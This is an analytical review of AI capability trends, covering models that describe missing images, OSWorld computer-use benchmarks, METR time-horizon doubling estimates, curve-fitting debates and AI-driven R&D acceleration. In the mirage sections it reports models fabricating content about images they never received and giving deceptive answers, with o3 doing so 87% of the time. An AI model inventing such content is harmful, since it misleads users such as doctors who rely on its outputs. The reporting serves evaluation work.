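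Marcus's argument is stronger where he cites earlier work on what models fail to see. BabyVision, which tests models on tangled lines and stacked blocks, is better evidence of poor visual perception than a high mirage score, because models fail its tasks even when given the image.

It is harder to tell whether a model ignores an image it has been given. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this inside two open-weight models. They gave the models real images and labelled a response "mirage-like" if it closely matched what the model wrote without the image. They then trained simple classifiers to predict the label from the model's internal activity. On VQA-RAD, these were right 72% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A classifier given only the text of the responses was right about 60% of the time. On MMMU-Pro, predictions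 from internal activity were less accurate, at 58% to 65%.

Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the words alone. In the other, it forms something like a false picture internally and answers from that. Cleaning up a benchmark's text would help with the first kind but not the second. Their labels leave room for doubt, because a model that carefully analyzed an X-ray could still write much the same answer as it would have guessed without it, and that answer would be labeled mirage-like.

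A model that invents an image is dangerous because, if an upload fails in a hospital's software, the doctor may receive a diagnosis based on an image that the model made up. Before the Stanford study, OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on requests with missing content and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't answer, according to the company's 2025 safety report on the model. On questions about charts whose images OpenAI had removed, the reasoning version of GPT-5 gave deceptive answers 9% of the time, compared with 87% for the earlier o3. Yet GPT-5 was among the models that Asadi and colleagues found described missing images more than 60% of the time. The two tests used different questions and graders, so neither figure is a general rate.

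Neither the developers nor the teams behind the six benchmarks appear to have replied publicly to the study. Other researchers have worked on remedies. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate program to check whether the image matches the question, and withholds the answer if it doesn't. Across 14 models, this cut the mirage rate from 57–75% to 7.5%. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) instead retrained ten models to refuse when the image was blank or wrong. Their mirage rates fell from 45–88% to 3–18%, but the models also refused some questions that came with the right image.

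### The effect on growth rates

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 60% on a visual benchmark with the images and 45% without them, and that a year later its successor scores 80% and 60%. The published score rises by 20 points, but 15 of those points also appear when the images are removed. The part of the score that depends on the images rises by only 5 points, from 15 to 20.

In percentage terms, though, the total score and the visual part grow at the same rate, because the mirage score is 75% in both years. The total rises from 60 to 80 and the visual part from 15 to 20, both increases of a third. A high mirage score doesn't distort percentage growth as long as it stays constant. If the successor had scored 65% without images, the visual part would have stayed at 15 points. If it had scored 45%, the visual part would have more than doubled, to 35. The error rate halves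 from 40% to 20% in all of these cases, so they can't be distinguished by halving times like those for MMMU-Pro.

Subtracting one score from the other can also mislead, because images can add fewer points when the score without them is higher. In the original example, images could add at most 55 points in the first year and 40 in the second. The first model gained 15 of the 55 (27%), and its successor gained 20 of the 40 (50%). By that measure, the use of images improved much faster than the rise from 15 to 20 points suggests.

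The difference between scores with and without the image can also hide changes that cancel out. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark based on Japanese medical licensing exams, found that images raised the score of one small medical model, Hulu-Med 4B, by only 0.3 points. The model got 8.3% of the questions right only with the image and 8.0% right only without it.

No study appears to have tracked, across many generations of models, how much of their scores comes from the text and how much from the images. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) comes closest. It tested 28 models on 1,116 science questions, with and without the images. Average accuracy was 35.5% with images and 21.0% without them. The spread between models shrank from 38.6 points to 18.5 without images, as one would expect if the better models were also better at using images. But the study compares models with each other, so it doesn't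 show a trend over time.

Asadi and colleagues report figures for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. On MMMU-Pro, the newer model scored 13 points higher with images and 5 points lower without them, so the gain from images doubled from 18 points to 36. It also roughly doubled on the two medical tests. For this pair, the rise in published scores understates how much the part that depends on images grew. But one pair of models isn't enough to show a trend, and Gemini 3 Pro may have scored lower without images partly because it declined to answer more often.

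## Does performance on visual computer tasks double as fast as performance on software tasks?

Performance on visual computer tasks probably doubles as fast as performance on software tasks, but from a much lower level. In early 2025, the best models had a time horizon of an hour or two on software tasks and only a minute or two on visual computer tasks. Both horizons were doubling every few months. Later scores suggest that the horizon for computer use still doubles every three to six months and still trails software by about two years. These estimates are rougher than those for software because they come from overall scores on a single family of tests.

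OSWorld's desktop tasks test multimodal reasoning directly, since the model has to find the right button in a screenshot and work out what pressing it will do. They also test planning and knowledge of office software, so better vision alone may not explain a rising score.

### METR's comparison of nine benchmarks

In July 2025 METR estimated time horizons for nine existing benchmarks, mostly from results others had published. For each benchmark it needed the scores of many models and a rough estimate of how long the tasks take people. For OSWorld it took the lengths of the demonstrations in the original paper and divided them by 0.7236, the human success rate, to get the expected working time until somebody succeeds. A two-minute demonstration counts as about 2 minutes 46 seconds.

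METR's formula has two unknowns for each model, the horizon h and the slope b. METR could estimate both where it had results for individual tasks, or for groups of easy and hard ones. OSWorld's leaderboard gave only one percentage score per model, so METR assumed that b was about 0.6, the average on its software tasks, and searched for the horizon that would produce that score.

The estimated horizon depends heavily on the assumed value of b. A model that completes 75% of two-minute tasks has a horizon of about 7 minutes if b is 0.6, and about 25 minutes if b is 0.3. On its own software tasks, METR found that the shortcut gave horizons within a factor of two of those from the full method, and usually within 25%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, the shortcut exaggerated growth because the true slope is much steeper than 0.6. METR could not run the same check on OSWorld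 because it had no task-by-task results.

Time horizons on science questions, mathematics contests and programming ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons on OSWorld and on WebArena, a test of tasks on websites, were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential.

Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain part of the gap. The OSWorld paper reports them in more than 75% of the 550 failures it examined, often after the model had planned the right steps. But agents on WebArena, which can read a page's underlying structure as text, did about as badly. METR therefore doubted that inaccurate clicks explained the whole gap.

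Counting the doublings in the gap between two horizons converts it into a time lag. A factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings and a factor of 100 is 6.6, so at four months per doubling, computer use was 23 to 27 months behind software. The lag stays constant only while both horizons double at the same rate, but a small difference in rates changes it slowly. If computer use doubled every five months and software every four, the lag would grow by about five months over two years. If the rates stay close, a regulator could treat what models do on software tasks today as a rough preview of what they will do on visual computer tasks in about two years.

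### Driving and video

Tesla's driver-assistance system, sold as Full Self-Driving, improved far more slowly. METR estimated that its horizon doubled about 0.6 times a year, or once every 20 months. At that rate, a horizon grows about 3.5-fold in three years, while one that doubles every four months grows 512-fold.

For Tesla's self-driving software, METR used a different method, based on drivers' records of how far the car travels before a person has to take over, which are collected on the website Tesla FSD Tracker. METR converted those distances into minutes, assuming 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways, and multiplied the average time between takeovers by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. If takeovers happen at random and at a constant rate, a car that averages 60 minutes between them has a 50% chance of driving at least about 42 minutes without one.

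The figure has weaknesses. Owners may use the system only where they expect it to work, and METR thinks that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is probably far ahead of Tesla. Still, this is the only measure in the study that comes from everyday use rather than a benchmark. METR expects benchmarks to be easier than real work because tasks that are easy to run and score are also easy to train on. The slow progress in driving could mean that benchmark trends overstate progress in ordinary use, or just that driving is unusually hard, and data from one product can't show which.

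METR gave no horizon for video, because longer clips were hardly more difficult than short ones. One possible reason is that most of a long clip is irrelevant to the question. To test this, METR ran the small model GPT-4o-mini on the 3,000 questions of CG-Bench, which marks the segments needed to answer each question. Each doubling in the length of those segments lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 0.3. Length therefore did not have a strong effect even when counting only the relevant footage.

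### The repairs to OSWorld

Any trend in computer use after mid-2025 has to account for changes to the OSWorld test. OSWorld was released in April 2024, and its tasks began to break almost immediately because many used live websites. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, describes the repairs. The lab had spent more than 400 hours checking the tasks before release, but it still received about 300 reports of faults from companies and researchers. About ten people spent roughly two months fixing them.

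Some websites had started to block automated visitors or ask them to prove they were human. Others had changed their layout, so the scoring program looked for the answer in the wrong place. One task required a model to export internet speed test results as a file, but the site had removed the export button.

Other faults had been there from the start. One task asked for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, which had an empty line between them. It was reasonable either to change the spacing of that line or to leave it alone, so the scoring program had to accept both. The designers had marked another task as impossible, but models found a browser-style extension for the code editor that could complete it.

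XLANG Lab mostly corrected the scoring programs and left the instructions alone, to keep some continuity with earlier scores. It also moved the test to Amazon's cloud servers, where 50 copies can run at once and a full test takes minutes instead of more than ten hours. The lab asks developers to compare results only with others from the repaired version. Before the repairs, some teams changed the tasks, which made published scores hard to compare.

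The repairs probably raised scores somewhat, since models no longer lose points for correct answers that the old program rejected. A comparison of scores from 2024 and 2026 therefore reflects both better models and a fairer test.

### From 12% to 86%

By most accounts, the best model at OSWorld's launch scored about 12%. When XLANG Lab reran the leading models on the repaired version in July 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 43.9%. CoACT-1, a system that combines several models and can also write code, reached 60.8%. In March 2026, OpenAI reported 47.3% for the earlier GPT-5.2 and 75.0% for the new GPT-5.4, which it said had surpassed the human score of 72.4%. By August, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% in a single run, according to the *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), the AI company Yutori's copy of the official results.

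METR's formula turns such scores into a rough doubling time. The following is a back-of-the-envelope calculation and not a published estimate. If all tasks are equally long, the number of doublings between two scores is

doublings = (logit p₂ − logit p₁) ÷ b

where p₁ is the earlier score and p₂ the later one. The logit of 12% is −1.99 and the logit of 86% is 1.82, a difference of 3.81. With b = 0.6 that makes 6.3 doublings in 28 months, or one every 4.4 months. The table repeats the calculation for other slopes and for two pairs of scores that both come from the repaired test.

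| Scores compared | Months between | Doubling time if b = 0.3 | If b = 0.6 | If b = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch (about 12%) and Claude Fable 5 (86.0%) | 28 | 2.2 months | 4.4 months | 7.4 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (43.9%) and Claude Fable 5 (86.0%), repaired test only | 12 | 1.8 months | 3.5 months | 5.9 months |
| CoACT-1 (60.8%) and Intelligence-Indeed Agent (90.2%), systems that also write code | 12 | 2.0 months | 3.9 months | 6.5 months |

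The starting score matters less than the slope, b. When b is low, success hardly changes with task length, so a given rise in the score corresponds to many more doublings than it would if b were high.

Treating all tasks as equally long probably makes the doubling times look somewhat too long. When a test mixes short and long tasks, its average score rises more gradually as the horizon grows, so the same rise in score takes more doublings. The repairs may have raised scores without any improvement in the models, which would make doubling times measured from the launch score look too short.

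Test settings can matter as much as several months of progress. On Yutori's list, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with a limit of 15 steps per task and 62.9% with a limit of 100. With b = 0.6, the extra steps multiply its apparent horizon by about 2.6, as much as six months of progress would at one doubling every 4.4 months.

Image quality also had a large effect. OpenAI first reported 64.7% for GPT-5.3-Codex, but the same model scored 74.0% once a new setting provided screenshots at their original resolution. GPT-5.2 predates the setting, so higher resolution may also explain some of the jump from its 47.3% to GPT-5.4's 75.0%. Neither OpenAI model is on the official list, so these remain the company's own figures.

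### What people scored

The claim that GPT-5.4 surpassed human performance is based on scores from two versions of the test. The human score of 72.4% comes from the original study, and XLANG Lab still used it after the repairs. If the old scoring programs also rejected some correct work by people, people would score higher on the repaired test. GPT-5.4's lead of 2.6 points could then disappear, although Claude Fable 5's lead of nearly 14 points probably would not.

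A larger problem is that OSWorld's tasks are short. A typical one takes a person about two minutes and involves one or two programs. Matching people's success rate on such tasks falls short of doing an office job, where mistakes in the first ten minutes can ruin the next two hours of work.

### OSWorld 2.0

In June 2026 Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), many of them from XLANG Lab, published *OSWorld 2.0*, a successor with 108 much longer tasks. Two annotators estimated how long each task would take a skilled user. The median was about 1.6 hours, 48 times that of the original test. To avoid more broken websites, the team built 31 of its own, including copies of an email service, a bank and a team chat. Some tasks change while the model works on them, for example when a message arrives with new instructions.

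In one task, the model has to file a researcher's expense claim for a conference trip. It must read the reimbursement rules, find the receipts in an inbox, check them against bank charges, look up the employee number in an old claim, fill in the form and attach the evidence. One agent submitted the claim after 493 steps, but it made mistakes with the daily allowance and left out some images. It earned a partial score of 0.76. An accounts department would probably send that claim back, so it makes sense to look first at how many tasks a model finishes completely.

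By that measure, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, completing 20.6% of the tasks. Its average partial score was 54.8%. Its runs cost about $72 per task, or roughly $350 per completed task. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of the tasks, at about $25 per attempt. On the old test, Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5%.

Full completion is a strict standard, because a task has 27 checkpoints on average and the model must pass them all. Someone with a 98% chance of passing each checkpoint independently would complete only 58% of tasks with 27 checkpoints. Annotators worked through every task to make sure it was possible, but Yuan and colleagues give no human success rate to compare with the 20.6%. Models clearly can't yet complete most of this work, by a wide margin, but it is less clear how they compare with an ordinary office worker.

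Success also fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 completed 24% of tasks that take people under 45 minutes and 17% of those that take between 90 and 137 minutes. None of the four models in this analysis, which didn't include Claude Opus 4.8, completed any of the 17 longest tasks.

The researchers found that models lost track of requirements, guessed when they should have asked the user, and often stopped without checking their work. These failures had become a bigger problem than poor clicking. In a purchasing task, new messages changed the budget and the approved supplier, but models carried on with the old plan. They used less than 7% of their steps to find and fix their own errors.

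Some failures did involve vision. On a travel site, a model had to close an advertisement that drifted across the screen. The model saw only a still screenshot, and the button had moved by the time it clicked. In another task, a model had to rebuild a metal bracket from an engineering drawing, and it produced a plausible-looking part with the wrong geometry.

Models can often avoid using the screen, however. GPT-5.5 worked mainly through code, files or direct requests to the software in 77 of the 108 tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so in only 15 and usually combined code with clicks. One task was to play the dinosaur game built into the Chrome browser. GPT-5.5 passed by inserting into the page a program that read the pixels and pressed the keys. This is a success at using a computer, but it is little evidence of how well the model reacts to moving images.

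### Putting the two tests together

The "human-level" result was genuine, but it applied only to short tasks. Under METR's formula with b = 0.6, a model with a 16-minute horizon would complete about 86% of two-minute tasks and 17% of 96-minute ones, close to Claude Opus 4.8's scores of 83.5% and 20.6%.

The successor also helps with the weakest part of the doubling-time estimate. METR had to assume a value for b because it had only one percentage per model, but it noted that two tests of different lengths in the same field would allow a rough estimate. Five models now have scores on both tests. For each of them,

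b = (logit of the score on the short test − logit of the score on the long test) ÷ log₂(96 ÷ 2)

where 96 and 2 are the typical task lengths in minutes. For Claude Opus 4.8 the logits are 1.62 and −1.35 and the denominator is 5.58, so b is about 0.53.

| Model | OSWorld-Verified (%) | OSWorld 2.0, full completion (%) | Implied slope b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5 | 20.6 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1 | 8.3 | 0.60 |
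| Kimi K2.6 | 73.1 | 4.6 | 0.72 |
| MiniMax M3 | 75.2 | 4.6 | 0.74 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 73.3 | 2.8 | 0.82 |

The slopes lie between 0.53 and 0.82, a much narrower range than 0.3 to 1.0. Applying them to the three comparisons in the earlier table gives doubling times of roughly three to six months, compared with METR's range of two to six months for science, mathematics and programming.

METR warns that this way of estimating b can mislead, because two tests never differ only in length. OSWorld 2.0 has stricter scoring and more surprises, which would make the slope look too steep and the doubling time too long. It also gives models more opportunity to use code, which has the opposite effect.

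Yuan and colleagues are more sceptical. They conclude that trends in software horizons carry over "only partially" to computer use, because tasks that are quick for people are often hard for agents. Among tasks that take people less than half an hour, 44.4% were hard for the models and only 11.1% were easy. The drifting advertisement shows how that can happen. But these percentages would fit a group of only nine tasks, with four hard and one easy. The researchers also averaged over five models, including weak ones, so a task could count as hard even if the best model did well on it. Their explanation may be right, but this evidence for it is weak.

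The table also shows that by 2026 OSWorld scores did little to distinguish some models. Four of them scored between 72% and 75%, about the same as people. On the longer tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 8.3% and Qwen 3.7 Plus completed 2.8%. The other three developers may have tuned their models to short tasks like OSWorld's, or their models may be worse at long ones. Either way, a buyer who relied on the OSWorld scores would have expected all four to be about equally useful.

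With a slope of 0.53, both of Claude Opus 4.8's scores imply a computer-use horizon of about 16 minutes. METR's longest software horizon had reached at least 16 hours by May 2026. That is about 60 times as long, or six doublings, which at four months each would again take roughly two years. The methods differ too much for a precise comparison, but the results don't suggest that computer use has caught up.

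To complete half of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a model would need a horizon of about 96 minutes, which is 2.5 doublings above 16 minutes. If the horizon keeps doubling every three to six months, some model should reach that between early and late 2027.

### Later scores on OSWorld 2.0

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the new model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, against 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 72.6% is a partial score, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier 20.6%. Tabbit, which reproduces the test conditions from OpenAI's table, notes that it also comes from the August version of the test and a subset of tasks that run offline. This makes even a comparison with Claude Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8% unreliable. Yuan and colleagues used the June version and accept comparisons only between results from the same version.

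The software around the model can also differ. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports that its system for running agents on long tasks lets the model type commands directly into the operating system as well as click, whereas the official tests of most models relied mainly on the screen.

A partial score also doesn't show how many tasks a model finished. In the June results, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had almost the same partial score, 49.5% and 48.9%, but GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 18.2%. GPT-6 Astra's partial score of 72.6% therefore can't show whether it is ahead of the timetable for 2027.

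The clearer gain is in speed. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol about 75, while the median task takes a person about 96. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model fills in forms and moves between web pages "often at superhuman speed" (Fortune, 2026). This speed is most useful to employers on tasks the model finishes correctly, because a person still has to find and fix the mistakes in the rest.

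## Do the data fit an exponential better than a curve that levels off?

So far, an exponential fits better. In 2026, time horizons on software tasks rose well past the level at which one published S-shaped curve would have flattened out, and faster than the exponential trend METR had fitted in 2025. This evidence comes mainly from software tasks and from indices that combine many benchmarks. It can show whether the general methods behind AI progress, many of which multimodal models also depend on, are reaching their limits, but not whether visual ability itself is growing exponentially. No study appears to have compared the two kinds of curve on image or video tests.

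Scores on tests like MMMU-Pro can't show whether ability is growing exponentially or levelling off, because scores capped at 100% eventually level off either way. The forecast that some model will complete half of OSWorld 2.0 during 2027 assumes that the computer-use horizon will keep doubling. For now, the best evidence for or against that assumption is the longer record on software tasks.

### METR's straight line

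In 2025 Kwa and colleagues plotted the time horizons of leading models against their release dates and fitted the line

ln h = β₀ + β₁d

where h is the 50% time horizon, d is the release date, β₀ sets the height of the line and β₁ its slope. The doubling time is ln 2 ÷ β₁. If d is in months, a slope of 0.099 gives METR's doubling time of seven months.

The exponential fitted very well, with an R² of 0.98. A straight line through the horizon in minutes did much worse, as did a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a definite date. Kwa and colleagues also considered a logistic curve in an appendix, but set it aside because its inflection point seemed to lie far in the future. They predicted that within five years AI systems would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. Going from one hour to a working month of about 167 hours takes 7.4 doublings, or a little over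 four years at seven months each.

A high R² is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a horizon doubles every eight months for five years, then stops growing in the sixth. A straight line through the logarithms of seven yearly measurements still has an R² of 0.98. If growth instead speeds up in the sixth year to one doubling every four months, the R² is also 0.98. The statistic mostly reflects the five years of steady growth, so it can't show whether the growth rate has just begun to change.

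Yet *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) treats the trend as settled. It extends the seven-month trend to 2030 and concludes that AI will then be about 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4. That figure compares the lengths of tasks, which isn't the same as ability, and it holds only if the trend continues unchanged for several more years.

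### A curve with a ceiling

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's own data fit a plateau at least as well. They took the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and fitted a logistic curve:

h = γσ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here γ is the ceiling, δ₁ sets how steeply the curve rises, and δ₂ shifts it earlier or later. The best fit had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out.

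They compared the curves by mean squared error, the average squared difference between predicted and measured horizons. The error was 27.37 for the logistic curve and 339.93 for METR's exponential. With horizons in minutes, these are typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes.

Two measurements are enough for a rough estimate of where this logistic curve levels off. METR's horizon for o1, from December 2024, was about 40 minutes according to the newsletter Understanding AI, and its original figure for GPT-5, from August 2025, was 137 minutes. The logistic curve that passes through both points and has its inflection on 6 June 2025 is at about 110 minutes on that day. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point, so this one levels off at about 220 minutes.

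The published error also puts an upper limit on the curve's ceiling. A mean squared error of 27.37 over 15 models gives a total of 411, so the curve can't miss any single model by more than the square root of 411, or about 20 minutes. It must therefore have been below about 157 minutes when GPT-5 came out. That was two months after the inflection point, where the curve reaches half its ceiling, so the ceiling must be less than twice 157 minutes, or about five and a quarter hours.

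The estimated curve also shows how much more weight squared errors in minutes give to the newest models. It puts the horizon of GPT-4, from March 2023, at 16 seconds, but METR measured about four minutes. That error, a factor of 15, adds only about 14 to the total squared error, while a 15% error on GPT-5 would add about 420. On METR's logarithmic scale, the GPT-4 error would be nearly four doublings and the GPT-5 error a fifth of one.

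A curve can therefore score best in this comparison by matching the last few models closely, even if it is far off for the early ones. METR's line couldn't do this, because METR fitted it to minimise errors in the logarithm. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and that they tested the curves on the same data they had used to fit them. METR also considers its estimates for individual models uncertain by a factor of two, so a curve that typically misses them by only five minutes is probably matching some of the noise.

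### One method after another

The paper's second model gives a reason to expect a plateau. It divides ability into what the base model can do and what reasoning training adds. Developers train a reasoning model to work through intermediate steps before it answers, often by rewarding it when the final answer is correct. OpenAI's o1-preview, in September 2024, was the first prominent example. The model is

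h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

where b is the ability of the base model, r is the contribution of reasoning, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each counts. For a model without reasoning training, r is zero. If a better base model raises the horizon from 10 to 20 minutes and reasoning training multiplies it by four, the result is 80 minutes.

When Ge and colleagues gave both b and r a logistic shape, the base curve had its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning curve on 6 June 2026. The combined forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then began to level off. The combined forecast's mean squared error was 203.69, compared with 2,874.67 when both parts were exponential.

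They also proved a theorem about products of logistic curves whose inflection points are evenly spaced. The product grows exponentially before the first inflection point, keeps growing quickly but at a declining rate until the last, and then levels off. A chart could therefore look roughly exponential for years while each method behind it, in turn, stopped producing gains.

With three such curves, for example, the product first grows about 20-fold per unit of time. Once the first curve has levelled off, it grows about sevenfold, then less than threefold, and finally hardly at all. On a logarithmic chart, growth in such a pure product can only slow down. Growth in the fitted model can also speed up, because its formula includes a "1 +", so reasoning hardly affects the horizon until r becomes large.

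### The horizons of 2026

Understanding AI gives a horizon of about six hours for GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). By May, the longest horizon METR had measured was at least 16 hours. All of these exceed the upper limit of five and a quarter hours, but METR had revised its tasks in the meantime, which raised GPT-5's horizon from 137 minutes to about three hours, so it is fairer to express each result as a multiple of GPT-5's horizon on the same version of the test.

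| Model | Months after GPT-5 | Logistic curve | Exponential, seven-month doubling | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 4 |
| Longest horizon by May 2026 | 9 | 1.5 | 2.4 | at least 5 |

The logistic column uses the estimated ceiling of 220 minutes, which is 1.6 times GPT-5's original horizon. That ceiling could be right only if METR overestimated the latest model's horizon by more than a factor of three relative to GPT-5's. An error that large is possible in one measurement, but all three results lie above the curve and the gap widens with each one, so the early plateau didn't happen.

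By May, METR's original exponential was also too low, by about a factor of two. An official who started from GPT-5 and planned around a doubling every seven months would have expected a 16-hour horizon to arrive seven or eight months later than it did.

AI forecasts rarely get a test this clear. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that too few forecasts have known outcomes to judge the field's methods, and urged researchers to compare predictions with outcomes systematically. Ge and colleagues had asked for the same kind of check, and considered both the plateau and continued exponential growth plausible.

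The results don't rule out a ceiling at some higher level, since a logistic curve can be refitted to the newer data with a later inflection point. They also don't refute the idea that growth depends on a succession of new methods. If reasoning training was the main cause of the gains since 2024, and nothing comparable follows it, progress could still slow down. This has become difficult to check on METR's tasks, because *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

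The second model puts the inflection point for base models in late 2024, which looks doubtful. OpenAI has published the log-perplexity of 13 of its base models on a fixed sample of its own code. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Base models therefore seem to have started improving faster when, under the second model, they should have been levelling off. However, the figures cover only one company's models and only code, so they are poor evidence about how well base models handle images.

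### A steeper slope since 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers a wider range of tests than METR's software tasks. Epoch AI dates a change in the index's trend to April 2024, after which the best score rose about 15 points a year, up from about 8. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that 5 points correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon, so the doubling time fell from about seven and a half months, which is close to METR's original estimate, to four. The four-month figure fits the results from 2026 much better. It predicts time horizons 2.0, 2.8 and 4.8 times GPT-5's, and the measured multiples were 2, 4 and at least 5.

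Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more carefully in April, using the index, the logarithm of METR's horizons, a combined mathematics index and the programming test WeirdML V2. It fitted eight curves to the data up to a certain date, used each to predict the next six months of results, then moved the date forward and repeated this. This method avoids the main weakness of Ge and colleagues' comparison because it scores curves only on data that was not used to fit them.

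On three of the four measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for models with reasoning training and one for models without it. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that steepen continuously did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI doesn't claim to know the exact growth rate. It also cautions that reasoning training arrived at the same time as other changes, such as letting models use more computation to answer each question.

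None of the eight curves was logistic. Five could only bend upwards and one was a single straight line, so only the two with separate segments could show a slowdown. The better-fitting of those two became steeper instead. This is good evidence that growth had not slowed by early 2026, but weak evidence on whether a distant ceiling exists.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. Its models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such conditions. The data also covered only about a year before the reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

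### Progress inside Anthropic

A second speed-up may have begun in late 2025. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. It compared the slope of Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index before and after October 2025. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the company had made about two years of progress at its earlier rate in one year.

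METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The estimate includes models that Anthropic had not released. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the public document for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model had given a figure of 1.7, and METR attributes the difference to the newer models.

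More than one trend can fit a few data points. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had an AI model redraw METR's graph in several ways. One version combined a sudden jump at Claude Mythos, a larger family of models, with a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, and it also fit the data well. If that version is right, part of the 1.9 would reflect a single increase in model size, which needn't happen again every year.

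The cause of the acceleration matters more for forecasts than the exact number. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. According to Infobae, METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, but stresses that this share is very uncertain. If METR is right, each better model could help build the next one sooner, and the trend could keep steepening.

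The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist disagrees. In a comment on METR's report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, he points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to help much with research. Anthropic's models sped up later, and he suggests that this was the same one-time gain from reasoning training, arriving a year after OpenAI's. Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, adds that developers increased spending on the new methods from a very low base. Such spending can grow unusually fast for a while but then has to slow down.

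This explanation fits the public record fairly well. The industry's best score on the Epoch index has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024, with no second break in the trend. The sharp fall in OpenAI's log-perplexity counts against it, because log-perplexity is measured on base models, before reasoning training. Both causes may have contributed, and METR itself says that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025.

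Direct evidence on AI-assisted research is hard to interpret. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR gave these answers very little weight. Anthropic also reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concluded from this in July that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output, assuming the code was as good as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. Even if he is right, faster researchers may have to wait for computers to run their experiments, so doubling their output need not double the rate of progress.

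Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says the public must rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

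With access to information the public did not have, METR found that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A government that relied on the public report would have underestimated the pace even at the time.

### Which causes would carry over to vision?

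Training compute is the most general of the possible causes. Developers can use it for images and video as well as text and code, so its growth should support progress in all of them. But METR found that compute growth didn't cause Anthropic's recent acceleration, so that acceleration is no reason to expect compute growth to produce a similar one in vision.

Reasoning training should help with some visual problems more than others. Epoch AI notes that the measures that accelerated concern mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reward the correct ones. Many visual problems also have definite answers that a computer can check, such as a geometry question with a diagram or sorting a spreadsheet through screenshots. Uneven gains would fit Moonshot AI's comparisons from the first half of 2026, in which the lowest error rate on MathVision halved in under four months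 while the rate on MMMU-Pro hardly changed.

Checkable answers don't always lead to rapid progress, though. The BabyVision team rewarded a small model for correct answers to visual puzzles, and it got slightly worse at following lines. If the relevant detail in an image is lost before the model starts to reason, more practice at reasoning can't restore it. So AI may not improve at finding faint fractures in X-rays as quickly as it has at programming, even though experts can confirm the diagnosis afterwards.

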